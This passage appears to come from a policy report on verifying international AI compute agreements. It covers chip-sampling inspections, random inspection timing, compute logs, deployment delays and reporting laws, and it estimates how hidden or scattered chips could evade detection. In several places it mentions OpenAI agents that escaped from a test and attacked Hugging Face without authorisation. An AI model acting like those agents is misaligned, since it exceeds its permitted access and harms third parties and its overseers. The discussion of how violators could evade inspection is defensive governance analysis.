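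The developer keeps the second record, a transcript of each training run with enough information to prove how the run produced the weights in the snapshots. Inspectors choose chips at random, check that nobody has tampered with them, and read the snapshots. The developer must then produce the transcript behind each snapshot. If the transcript is genuine, inspectors can work out how much compute the run used and whether the rules allowed it. If the developer has no convincing transcript, inspectors have grounds for an accusation.

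The parties would also track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could build up a large stock outside the scheme. Consumer devices would be exempt, and developers could keep their models, data and settings confidential.

The hardest step is checking the transcript, which means showing that a particular training process produced particular weights. Computer scientists call this proof-of-learning. Shavit needed a new variant of it and listed this variant among the technical problems still to be solved.

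Shavit also calculated how many chips inspectors would have to sample for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation within 30 days.

### How many chips to check

Suppose a fraction f of the chips hold evidence of a forbidden run. An inspector who picks one chip at random misses the run with probability 1 − f. If the inspector picks n chips independently, the chance of missing it every time is (1 − f)^n, so

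probability of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

With f at 1 per cent and n at 300, this is about 95 per cent.

| Share of chips with evidence | Sample for 90% detection | Sample for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

The total number of chips affects the sample size only through f. If an owner has a million H100e and spreads a forbidden run of 10^25 FLOP over 90 days, the run needs about 3,200 chips, or 0.32 per cent of the total. Inspectors must then sample 931 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If the owner had twice as many chips, the sample would have to double too.

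Finishing the same run in nine days takes about 32,000 chips, and a sample of 92 is enough. A fast run is therefore easier to find in the records than a slow one of the same size, but inspectors have less time to find it before it ends.

The formula assumes that inspectors recognise the evidence whenever they pick a chip used in the run. If they recognise it only half the time, or if half the chips in the run happened to save no snapshot, the sample must be about twice as large.

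Larger samples also produce more false alarms from honest mistakes. If one lawful chip in a hundred has a faulty record, a sample of 300 will produce about three false alarms, and someone must investigate each one. The IAEA's advisers wanted false alarms in less than 5 per cent of cases. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a sample of 300 below that level, no more than about one lawful chip in 5,800 could fail the check.

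### When to visit

If inspectors come every 30 days, a violator who knows the schedule will start just after they leave, so inspectors won't see the evidence for 30 days. If they need another ten days to examine the transcripts, D is 40 days. With a response time, L, of two months, the exploitation window, W, has to be longer than 100 days.

Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty, who applied game theory to nuclear safeguards, analysed this kind of problem as an inspection game. The violator chooses when to start, the inspector chooses when to inspect, and each tries to anticipate the other's choice. In one version, the violator's payoff is the length of time the violation goes undetected.

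A small example shows how random timing can help. Everyone expects a check on day 90, and the inspector may make one extra check before then. If the extra check always falls on day 45, the violator can start on day 0, or just after day 45, and go undetected for 45 days. Suppose instead that the inspector picks the date at random, with probability 1/(90 − t) for day t. These probabilities add up to one by about day 57, so the extra check always comes by then.

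The violator's average lag is now 90/e days, or about 33, whichever day it starts up to day 57. If it waits from day t to the next day, it loses one day of undetected work. But there is a 1/(90 − t) chance that the extra check happens on that day, which would leave it undisturbed for the remaining 90 − t days. Waiting therefore gains it one day on average, which cancels the loss. If it starts after day 57, the lag is shorter.

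This works only if the violator can't tell when the check has happened. Inspectors could hide the timing by sampling stored records remotely. Physical visits are hard to miss, and a violator who sees the inspectors leave could start training that evening, knowing that nobody will return before day 90. To prevent this, a visit must never make the next one less likely. One way is to give every day the same chance of a visit, including the day after a visit.

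The table compares that rule with a known schedule for a violator who starts just after a visit. It assumes inspectors keep no records and see only the work in progress when they arrive.

| Length of run | Visit every 30 days | 1-in-30 chance of a visit each day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Never seen | 10% |
| 29 days | Never seen | 63% |
| 90 days | Always seen | 95% |

Random visits are much better than scheduled visits at detecting runs short enough to fit between scheduled visits, and slightly worse at detecting long runs. The average wait for a visit is 30 days in both cases. If the parties have a firm deadline for detection, they could combine the two by setting a maximum gap between visits and adding extra visits at random. Random visits alone would have to average about three per deadline period to give a 95 per cent chance of meeting the deadline.

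### Catching a run or reconstructing it

Visits without records are a poor way to find short runs, however many chips the inspectors examine. If inspectors visit on one random day in a 90-day period, there is a 10 per cent chance that a nine-day run is under way. With reliable snapshots, they could visit on the last day and still have a 95 per cent chance of finding the run by sampling 92 chips.

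By then, though, the run may have been over for almost three months. Records can support a finding and may arrive soon enough to prevent a lasting lead, but inspectors cannot stop the developer from completing the model unless they are alerted during the run.

Sensors might detect hidden training within seconds. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports a small experiment that detected it from the electric current that chips draw, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. D also includes the time people take to act on the alarm. OpenAI's staff failed to act on one about two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

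*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a way to reconstruct a data centre's past work. Devices called network taps record the traffic inside it. The owner stores the full records, and the inspector gets commitments, which are digital fingerprints that would no longer match if anyone altered the records. The inspector can demand a random part of the records at any later time. The owner loads that part into a secure computer that both sides have reason to trust, and the computer releases only an answer in a format agreed beforehand.

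To verify the records, the system repeats some of the calculations and compares different sources of evidence. Inspectors also monitor the site physically. The design depends on owners keeping the records for as long as an inspector might need them. If owners could delete records after 60 days, inspectors who came every 90 days would miss the records for a third of the work.

### Fortnightly reports from companies

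Companies could start keeping records without any new hardware. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company log every job on its chips and regularly publish how it divides its compute. Each log entry would give the chip-hours, chip type and time, details such as the user, model and data, and the identity of any AI agent that started the job.

People and AI systems would then sort the jobs by whether they improve AI capabilities. Training and experiments on better methods would count, as would any internal use of models to support them. In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities research uses 64 per cent of a company's compute, serving customers uses 19 per cent, and 7 per cent is idle. They concede that the line between capabilities research and other work is hard to define.

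The company might publish these figures every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Each report would include an error estimate and list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. A breach on the first day of a reporting period would therefore not appear in the figures for at least two weeks. If the audit took another week, D would be three weeks even if everything went well.

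Each report would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. By the same sampling formula, a mislabelled project that takes 10 per cent of the compute in this category has a 96 per cent chance of appearing in a given report, while one that takes 1 per cent has a 26 per cent chance. It would take ten reports, or 20 weeks, for the smaller project's chance of appearing at least once to reach 95 per cent, and a reader would still have to recognise from the description that it was mislabelled.

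Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their scheme is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to evade it. They argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under that pressure. At a large company, this is still a lot of computing. Anthropic's bill for the third quarter of 2026 would have been enough to rent about 2.3 million H100e. If the error means 6 per cent of all compute, it equals 138,000 H100e, which could perform 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP in two weeks, more than Meta used to pre-train Llama 3.1 405B.

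Much of an error that size might be thousands of small jobs logged in the wrong category, which a violator couldn't turn into a working model. But the auditor couldn't rule out a single hidden run from the totals alone, and would have to check the individual log entries.

The proposal also aims to slow capabilities research rather than ban particular models. In the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean suggest limiting this research to 15 per cent of a company's compute, and roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A company with 2.3 million H100e could still use its 15 per cent to train a model of 10^26 FLOP in just over eight days. A treaty that forbade such models would need both the logs and a separate rule about what they may contain.

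Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the reports through a channel that carries penalties for false ones. They accept that executives might lie anyway, or staff might hide work from their managers. A chief executive who is personally liable would have a reason to look for hidden work before the auditor does.

### Agreed delays before internal use

Making developers wait before they use a new model would also give inspectors time. Amodei's November essay proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which developers could not use a significantly better model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

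Such a wait lengthens W if the forbidden act comes before it. Suppose a run and its post-training together take 90 days, L is 60 days, and the other parties want to act before the developer uses the model. Without a waiting period, D has to be under 30 days. A 14-day wait raises the limit to 44 days, and a 60-day wait raises it to 90, which is enough time for several rounds of compute reports.

The delay adds time only if the developer complies with it. A developer that trains a model in secret is unlikely to hesitate to use it in secret. The delay is more useful against a developer that has crossed a limit by mistake, or that declares the model but disputes how much compute it took. It also helps when inspectors can detect internal use more easily than training, because the developer then can't use the model early without exposing itself.

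If the wait is the only rule, training is lawful and the violation starts with the first early use. Using the model becomes lawful when the waiting period ends. With a 14-day wait and fortnightly reports, the other parties might first learn of a breach after the wait was over. They could still punish the developer, but it would be too late to prevent the early use.

The parties also need to know when the wait starts. Anthropic counts from the end of training, but reinforcement learning has no obvious end. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that before using any saved version of a model, the developer file that version's hash with an auditor, then wait ten days at first and possibly up to 90 in later years. A hash is a short fingerprint of the exact weights, so the auditor can identify the version later without holding a copy.

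Under that rule, the developer may keep training the model during the wait, but every new version needs its own hash and waiting period. An auditor could approve early use in an emergency, for example if the new version was needed to counter a model already causing damage.

The delay would not prevent every kind of harm, because safety tests are allowed during the wait and the agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test. Anthropic's version leaves more room for harm. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes wording under which the company will not apply the model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". The company could still use the model to search for software flaws from the first day, as its staff did with Mythos Preview.

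Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, was scathing about the 14-day wait. He supposed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability. A 14-day wait for each generation would delay that point by at most 84 days, if the waits simply added up.

In computer models of AI progress, the effect is larger but still modest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The agreement between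 these estimates is weak evidence, because both come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress.

Lifland also looked at postponing a pre-training run by six weeks while other research continues. In the model this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is a little higher. The start date of a run may therefore matter less to parties who fear a lasting lead than what the developer's existing models are doing in the meantime.

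A longer delay would matter more. The AI Futures Project has suggested allowing only AIs that are at least nine months old to help with AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer a limit on research compute to a delay. They would ideally use both, because the limit slows research immediately and the delay has more effect in the long run.

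Either policy needs reliable compute records. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that a developer can evade a rule against using a new model by running it on chips that nobody monitors effectively. In that case, even a nine-month delay adds nothing to W.

### What the law already requires

Two laws set reporting deadlines for frontier developers, and both rely on the developer to recognize when the reporting period begins. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that the model will reach it.

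A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100e takes 29 days. It passes the 10^25 FLOP threshold on the third day, so the notice is due by day 17 at the latest, while the run is still going. On 500,000 H100e, the run takes six days and could end before the notice is due. A developer that planned the run would normally know earlier that it would cross the threshold, but outsiders would have trouble proving when it knew.

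California's SB 53, passed in 2025, deals mainly with safety incidents and published safety plans. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A model could therefore be in internal use for about three months before a summary covered it, about twice the 42 days that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally before announcing it.

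When a reporting deadline is counted from discovery, the report can still come long after the incident began. OpenAI recognised on 20 July that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Under a 15-day limit, its report would have been due on 4 August, 84 days after the agents' first unauthorised activity. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

| Measure | Clock starts | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Current-sensing experiment | Hidden training begins | 3.0 seconds (median) |
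| Compute reports (Dean and Larsen) | Reporting period begins | Two weeks, plus the audit |
| EU notice of a large model | Developer reaches the threshold or knows it will | Two weeks |
| SB 53 incident report | Developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger |
| Sampled chip inspections (Shavit) | Violation begins | 30 days, with 90% probability |
| SB 53 summary of internal risks | Previous summary | Normally three months |

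The legal deadlines resemble the intervals that researchers propose, but their purpose is to have honest developers tell one government what they know. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang observe that compute thresholds depend on self-reporting because there is no technical means of verifying training. A violator that reports nothing commits a further offence, but D continues until somebody else finds the run.

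### Which tools are ready

The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists four ways to check on developers: audits by people, software records, hardware that produces verifiable records of its own activity, and protection for whistleblowers. The methods that rely on people are the closest to working. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with the kind of outside evaluators he proposed in September. Companies could also start logging and auditing their compute soon, although a voluntary audit might not satisfy a rival government.

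Technical checks on training are further from ready. Shavit's scheme still needs a reliable way to prove where a snapshot came from. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove a statement about a calculation without revealing the data or the model, might eventually provide one. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that, according to recent analyses, these proofs are impractical for frontier training.

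Inference is easier to check than training, so some researchers want to start with it. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) defines inference-only verification as establishing that monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models. An inspector could pick some outputs at random, run the same model on the same inputs and compare the results. Since all training would be forbidden, nobody would have to argue about whether a particular run was too large.

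Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a model and then prove cryptographically that the model produced a given response. Combined with annawang's filed hashes, such proofs could show that the responses came from a model that had completed its waiting period. They would not show what the same chips did between responses, or what other chips did. Lui notes that inference-only schemes need separate measures to account for undeclared computation.

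Lui does not want the field to put all or most of its effort into inference-only checks. Training verification is harder, but it would let some training continue under agreed limits. Inference-only checks also don't fully address the concerns of parties who fear a rival's lasting lead, because a permitted model can be used entirely for AI research. The inspector would confirm that the permitted model was running but learn nothing about how much it had helped that research.

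Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that investment in verification now affects which agreements are politically possible later. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. An agreement to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres, and relying on inspectors and satellites to confirm the shutdown, until better tools allowed the owners to turn them back on.

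## Hidden chips: the secret project in AI 2040 and small scattered clusters

Inspectors can sample only the chips they know about. A government that expects to sign an agreement can hide some chips beforehand and train on them in an undeclared building. To catch it, the other parties first have to find the building, which can take far longer than checking records at a declared site.

*AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, includes the most detailed public estimate of what such a project could achieve. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence (AI that is smarter than people in every way) and delay it until 2040. The group calls this course Plan A and recommends it, but does not predict that governments will take it.

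### How many chips a government could hide

Plan A assumes that each government will cheat if it can. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the precautions in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones, partly through the manufacturers' customer records. They then move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can check the other's work.

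AI 2040 assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does it well, and that the United States searches competently. It estimates that China could still hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100e, before any later detection. In the branch of the scenario that follows a secret Chinese project, the project has only about 500,000 H100e, when the world has some 200 million.

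The government starts hiding chips before any agreement exists, and the violation begins when it submits a false declaration. By then the chips may already be installed and running, in which case the other parties don't get the extra time that construction would otherwise give them.

### Why the project would need more than a decade

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* predicts that a secret project of this size would take more than ten years to reach superintelligence. A reader asked in the comments why it would take so long, since the deal in the scenario stops the race roughly a year short of superintelligence. One of the authors replied that progress depends heavily on compute. Without the deal, about half of the world's 200 million H100e would be doing AI research, while the secret project would have half a million.

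In a follow-up post in *Plan A*, Larsen (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, gives the group's estimate that with a tenth of the compute, the final stretch to superintelligence would take about six times as long, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

The slowdown is less than tenfold because a project can partly make up for missing chips with better methods. In the model behind the estimate, a project with r times less compute has r times less for training. Its research on methods slows by a smaller factor, k, because compute is only one of the things research needs. The overall slowdown, N, lies between the two:

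N = k^(1/(1+β)) × r^(β/(1+β)),

where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 1 and research slows by a factor of 3.6, a tenfold cut in compute gives N = √(3.6 × 10) = 6. The model also treats k as a power of r, which makes N a power of r, about r^0.78.

The table extends this rule to larger cuts. It assumes that a leading company in an open race would have 20 million H100e, a fifth of the chips doing AI research, and would need one more year.

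| Hidden chips | Compute disadvantage | Time to do the same work | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e | 40 times | 18 years | 7–28 years |
| 1.5 million H100e | 13 times | 7.5 years | 4–10 years |
| 2.8 million H100e (1.4% of 200 million) | 7 times | 5 years | 3–6 years |

The authors' full model includes factors that this rule leaves out, so the table only checks the order of magnitude. It supports their estimate of a decade for a project with 500,000 H100e. But with the median amount of hidden compute, the project would finish in seven or eight years, before 2040. If the race had two years left when the deal began, every figure would double.

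### Six days and ten years

The same 500,000 H100e could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six days, according to the duration formula given earlier. This is consistent with the ten-year estimate because the two figures are exploitation windows (W) for different dangers.

If the parties want to prevent a forbidden model from existing, W is six days. No realistic detection lag (D) and response time (L) add up to less than that, so the parties would have to prevent the chips from being hidden. If they want to prevent a lasting lead, W is measured in years. In the scenario, a run of 10^26 FLOP would contribute little to a lead, because 200 million H100e could perform that many operations in 21 minutes.

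The window for harmful use is somewhere between the two. Within a few weeks, the project could probably have a model as good as the best of 2026. In Plan A, defenders would already have had better models for years and could have fixed many of the flaws that model might find. They would not have this advantage under an agreement that froze everyone at the 2026 level.

The same dependence on rivals came up when a commenter suggested destroying most existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories need. The commenter argued that restarting the race would then take 10 to 20 years. One of the authors thought the idea might be as good as Plan A, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips might pull ahead in a world that had destroyed most of its chips. The same project would gain little strategic advantage in Plan A, where declared AI keeps improving.

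The commenter answered that a secret AI would also find it harder to use its advantage there. It would have no large robot industry or declared data centres to take over, and other governments would notice if it started building them.

### What could shorten the decade

Plan A requires companies to publish their research methods, which a secret project could also read. The plan therefore calls for declared AI to improve mainly by adding chips, which the secret project can't copy, while regulators hold back improvements in method. It also predicts that companies will spend less on methods that competitors can use immediately. A commenter says that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, has accepted that most of the slowdown in methods has to come from regulation.

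Another commenter doubted that regulators could manage it. In the commenter's hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes only a vague account of a new technique. American officials take months to notice that it matters, and by then others have copied it. The commenter thought such regulation could slow progress in methods by at most a factor of two.

Suppose that is right, and that better methods would otherwise make compute six times as productive each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate. At half that pace on a logarithmic scale, compute would still become 88 times as productive in five years. The secret project's 500,000 H100e could then do what 44 million can do today. Declared companies would gain just as much, so the project would not catch up with them, but it could train far more dangerous models than the same chips could today.

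Some readers feared a more sudden breakthrough that would make superintelligence possible on modest hardware. One wanted to restrict the circulation of AI research and keep Chinese researchers constantly present in American laboratories and American researchers in Chinese ones. The reply was that both governments would then know the method, and each could use it in secret. Limits on publication would only keep it from smaller groups.

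Starting the deal late would also help anyone who cheats. The authors are much more worried about secret projects if the deal begins after AI is doing most of the programming of its successors. One reason is that, with the 18-fold slowdown in the table's first row, a project with three months of ordinary progress left would finish in four and a half years. It would also start with models that could do much of its research.

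For that reason, a secret project might try to steal a declared model instead of training its own. Alexander writes that in Plan A the data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model over the network would take decades, and that guards search people for storage devices. But Larsen lists as open questions whether governments could tell early on that they had prevented such theft, and how much a project could gain by distillation (training its own model on a stronger model's answers).

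### Whether anyone would find it

The estimate of hidden compute covers only what the Americans would miss during the diversion. They would then have years to look for the project. Defending the plan in the comments, a co-author wrote that by 2040 the parties would be very confident that no secret project existed, thanks to lie detectors and better ways of verifying what AI systems are doing. Without those tools, the co-author was less sure, but still thought a project this large would very likely be detected.

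It is unclear how much the plan depends on lie detectors. In another reply, the AI Futures Project put the chance of getting them under Plan A's limits on AI at about two in three, and said the plan's merits did not depend on them. Both replies can be right if espionage alone is good enough. If it isn't, there is about a one-in-three chance that the parties will lack the tool that was supposed to reassure them.

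Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that the CIA and NSA give all their staff polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that these are reliable for screening. He thinks even a weak test could help by showing investigators where to look.

The commenter who wanted to destroy the chip factories put the chance that spies would uncover a secret project at over 70 per cent, without giving a period. If the chance is 70 per cent over ten years and discovery is equally likely at any time, about 11 per cent of hidden projects are discovered each year, and half stay hidden for nearly six years. The chance of discovery in the first two months is only 2 per cent, so spies this effective would hardly ever interrupt a training run, though they would often prevent a lasting lead.

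Chip failures might also limit the project. The same commenter believed that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a ten-year project would have to replace nearly all of its chips and get each replacement past the controls on new chips.

Larsen reports that many of the scenario's authors had different intuitions about secret projects while they were writing, and that they remain substantially uncertain. The decade is a reasonable planning estimate for a project of half a million H100e, but it is not a guaranteed minimum.

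### Training across thousands of small sites

A violator could also spread its chips over many small sites. In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and a coalition led by the United States and China would monitor these clusters.

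According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the draft also bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP, and it requires monitoring of runs above 10^22 FLOP. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold, six months to reach the post-training limit, and five years to reach the training-run limit.

A violator could get around this by linking many such clusters over the internet. Each site keeps a copy of the model, trains it on a different part of the data and exchanges its adjustments with the others. The draft already forbade this, but as MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out, an owner whose site was discovered could deny doing anything prohibited. The site would be legal on its own, so inspectors would have to prove that it was connected to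 others, which would lengthen D.

The treaty relied on slow connections to make training across scattered clusters impractical. It also counted chips as one cluster if the links between them carried more than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than almost any connection outside a data centre. Sending a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes 64 seconds at that speed and 27 minutes over a one-gigabit line. Chips in a normal data centre exchange adjustments every few seconds. Scattered sites have to work alone for much longer between exchanges, which makes the training less efficient.

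To find out how much less, a MIRI researcher built a simulator that extrapolates the results of published experiments to larger networks than anyone has tried. MIRI's summary gives costs rather than training times, but the duration formula gives a lower limit on the times if we assume that slow connections don't lengthen training.

| Sites with 16 H100e each | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
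| 1 | 5 years | 495 years |
| 20 | 90 days | 25 years |
| 1,000 | 2 days | 6 months |
| 20,000 | 2 hours | 9 days |

Real networks would be slower, perhaps by several times. MIRI still found the method practical enough that it changed the draft, which would now also require owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

An evader wants memory because each site must hold the model or share it with other sites over slow links. An older A100 chip can have as much memory as an H100 but is only about a third as fast. The original rule allowed a site to have 50 A100s, with 4,000 gigabytes of memory in total, while the new one allows 16 A100s. MIRI calculates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces the evader to use five times as many sites. If each site had a fifth of the computing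 power assumed in the table, 20,000 sites would need at least 45 days to perform 10^26 FLOP.

MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such a network secret. The parties would have located most chips at the start, leaving few to hide. Inspectors who visited one site might find evidence that led them to the rest. The network would also need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one to set it up and maintain it.

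The last point is strong for a network of that size. Suppose 1,000 technicians each have a one-in-1,000 chance of reporting the network in any year. The chance that at least one of them reports it is then 63 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within two months. The evader will therefore probably finish a 45-day run before anyone reports the network, unless setting up the sites took many months and gave the technicians time to talk.

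The argument is much weaker for a small network. If slow connections between sites did not slow training, 20 sites could reach the treaty's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, and a few loyal technicians could run them. Such a run would not be very dangerous today, because it uses less than a third of the compute that DeepSeek used to pre-train V3 in 2024. But if methods improved sixfold a year, a run of that size in about two and a half years would match a 10^26 FLOP run today.

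For this reason, the draft treaty also restricts research into better methods, though a violator could hide the research too. Scher, who works at MIRI, cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so somebody who wants to advance the state of the art eventually needs more chips and becomes easier to detect.

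### Where the search stops working

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, asked which part of an agreement would fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrank. They considered preventing the misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips under control, and finding hidden chips. They concluded that finding hidden chips becomes infeasible first.

Inspectors have a last resort in the other two tasks. They can shut down a monitored data centre that they cannot check, and the parties can halt production at the few factories that make advanced chips. These measures still work when a violation needs only a few chips, although they become more burdensome because they must cover more owners. Hidden chips leave no such last resort, because nobody can shut down a site before finding it, and the smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary building.

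| Size of site | Power | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | About 10 MW | Cooling equipment far too large for the building |
| 1,000 H100e | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 H100e | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Cooling towers reveal large sites, because a site with 10,000 H100e needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor and buildings that small rarely have them. In one test, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The 10,000 H100e threshold for detection is based on that test alone. The test used public images, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

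These limits apply to owners who aren't hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The project in *AI 2040* would need either one site several times larger than 100,000 H100e or several sites. If each site had to stay under 10,000 H100e, the project would need more than 50, which would require more staff and create more chances of a leak.

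A violation may soon fit in a site that satellites miss. If methods keep improving sixfold a year, a run that now needs 100,000 H100e will need fewer than 10,000 after about 15 months.

A strict limit also makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten found proposals for outright bans at 10^24, 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. A violator would need about 320,000 H100e to break the highest limit within 90 days, which would be hard to hide in one place, but only about 320 to break the lowest. The lowest limit leaves a wider margin before a model becomes dangerous, but inspectors would have almost no chance of seeing the site from above, so they would have to control nearly every chip from the day the treaty began.

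### How late each source would be

Records of chip sales can show that chips are missing long before anyone knows where they went. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide, it traced 15.7 million to an owner, but it identified the buildings housing the chips for only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder and leave about a million chips, or 5 per cent of the total, unaccounted for. That is several times the share *AI 2040* expects a government to hide, so the scenario relies on much better records than the public has now.

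Such records also tend to arrive late. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported a pattern in trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Assuming a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, the difference would buy 80,000 chips. The analysis appeared about nine to 32 months after the shipments. Governments may have known earlier from secret sources, and a treaty could require monthly reports from manufacturers, which would shorten the lag considerably.

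Satellites could reveal a large site while workers are still building it, months before a training run begins, but they are little help if the owner puts the chips in an existing factory or underground.

Electricity records could show a new, steady load within a billing period or two, if the host country's utilities hand them over. A load of 10 megawatts stands out, but paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also use power around the clock. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States. A violator could also generate its own power.

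The lag for informants is the hardest to predict. An engineer may report a project on its first day, or nobody may ever report it. Iranian exiles exposed Natanz about a year after construction began, while intelligence services took at least two years to expose Fordow. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective means of finding secret projects. He suggests offering informants and their families asylum, and rewarding informants as the American securities regulator does. The regulator pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

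| Source | Likely lag | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Weeks with prompt reporting, otherwise months to years | The owner hid the chips before records began |
| Satellites | Weeks to months for a large new building | The site is small, underground or inside an existing building |
| Electricity records | One to several months | The load looks ordinary, or the site makes its own power |
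| Informants and spies | Days to many years | Few people know, and all are loyal or afraid |

The lags in the table are rough judgements, since nobody has yet searched for a data centre that a government was hiding in breach of an AI treaty. They run from when the evidence first appears until someone recognises it, and don't include the time the other parties need to accept the finding. A short-notice inspection could settle the matter quickly, but governments have been reluctant to demand one. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request such an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, with no right of refusal, but no member has ever requested one.

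Informants may also become scarcer as AI takes over research and secret projects need fewer people. If only 50 people knew of a project, and each had the same one-in-1,000 annual chance of reporting it as the technicians above, the chance of a report within a year would fall from 63 per cent to 5 per cent.

### Why the weakest check matters most

An agreement protects its parties only about as well as its weakest check, because a violator can choose where to cheat. Baker and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Suppose inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run in time at declared sites and a 20 per cent chance at hidden ones. A violator with hidden chips will use them, so the chance of catching it in time is 20 per cent, even if better monitoring raises the chance at declared sites to 99 per cent.

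The rule is only approximate, because hiding chips is expensive and some violators have none hidden. It also applies to different ways of cheating, not to several checks on the same way of cheating. If satellites miss half of all hidden sites and informants independently miss 70 per cent, both miss only 35 per cent. But the checks may fail together. A small site inside a mountain is hard to photograph and has few staff who could inform on it, so the chance that both checks miss it could be close to 70 per cent.

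Existing proposals focus mostly on the stronger checks. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found more emphasis on controlling monitored chips than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. They don't conclude that all research should shift to finding hidden sites, since progress there may be harder.

Better checks at declared sites can still help if a violator needs both hidden and declared sites. The violator might develop a new method on a few hidden chips, then use it for a large run in a declared data centre under a false description. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs at declared sites for unfamiliar methods. If the review works, the violator must also do its large runs on hidden chips, and it will be much slower with half a million H100e than with millions.

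## A pause between two powers: Gan's model of a shrinking window

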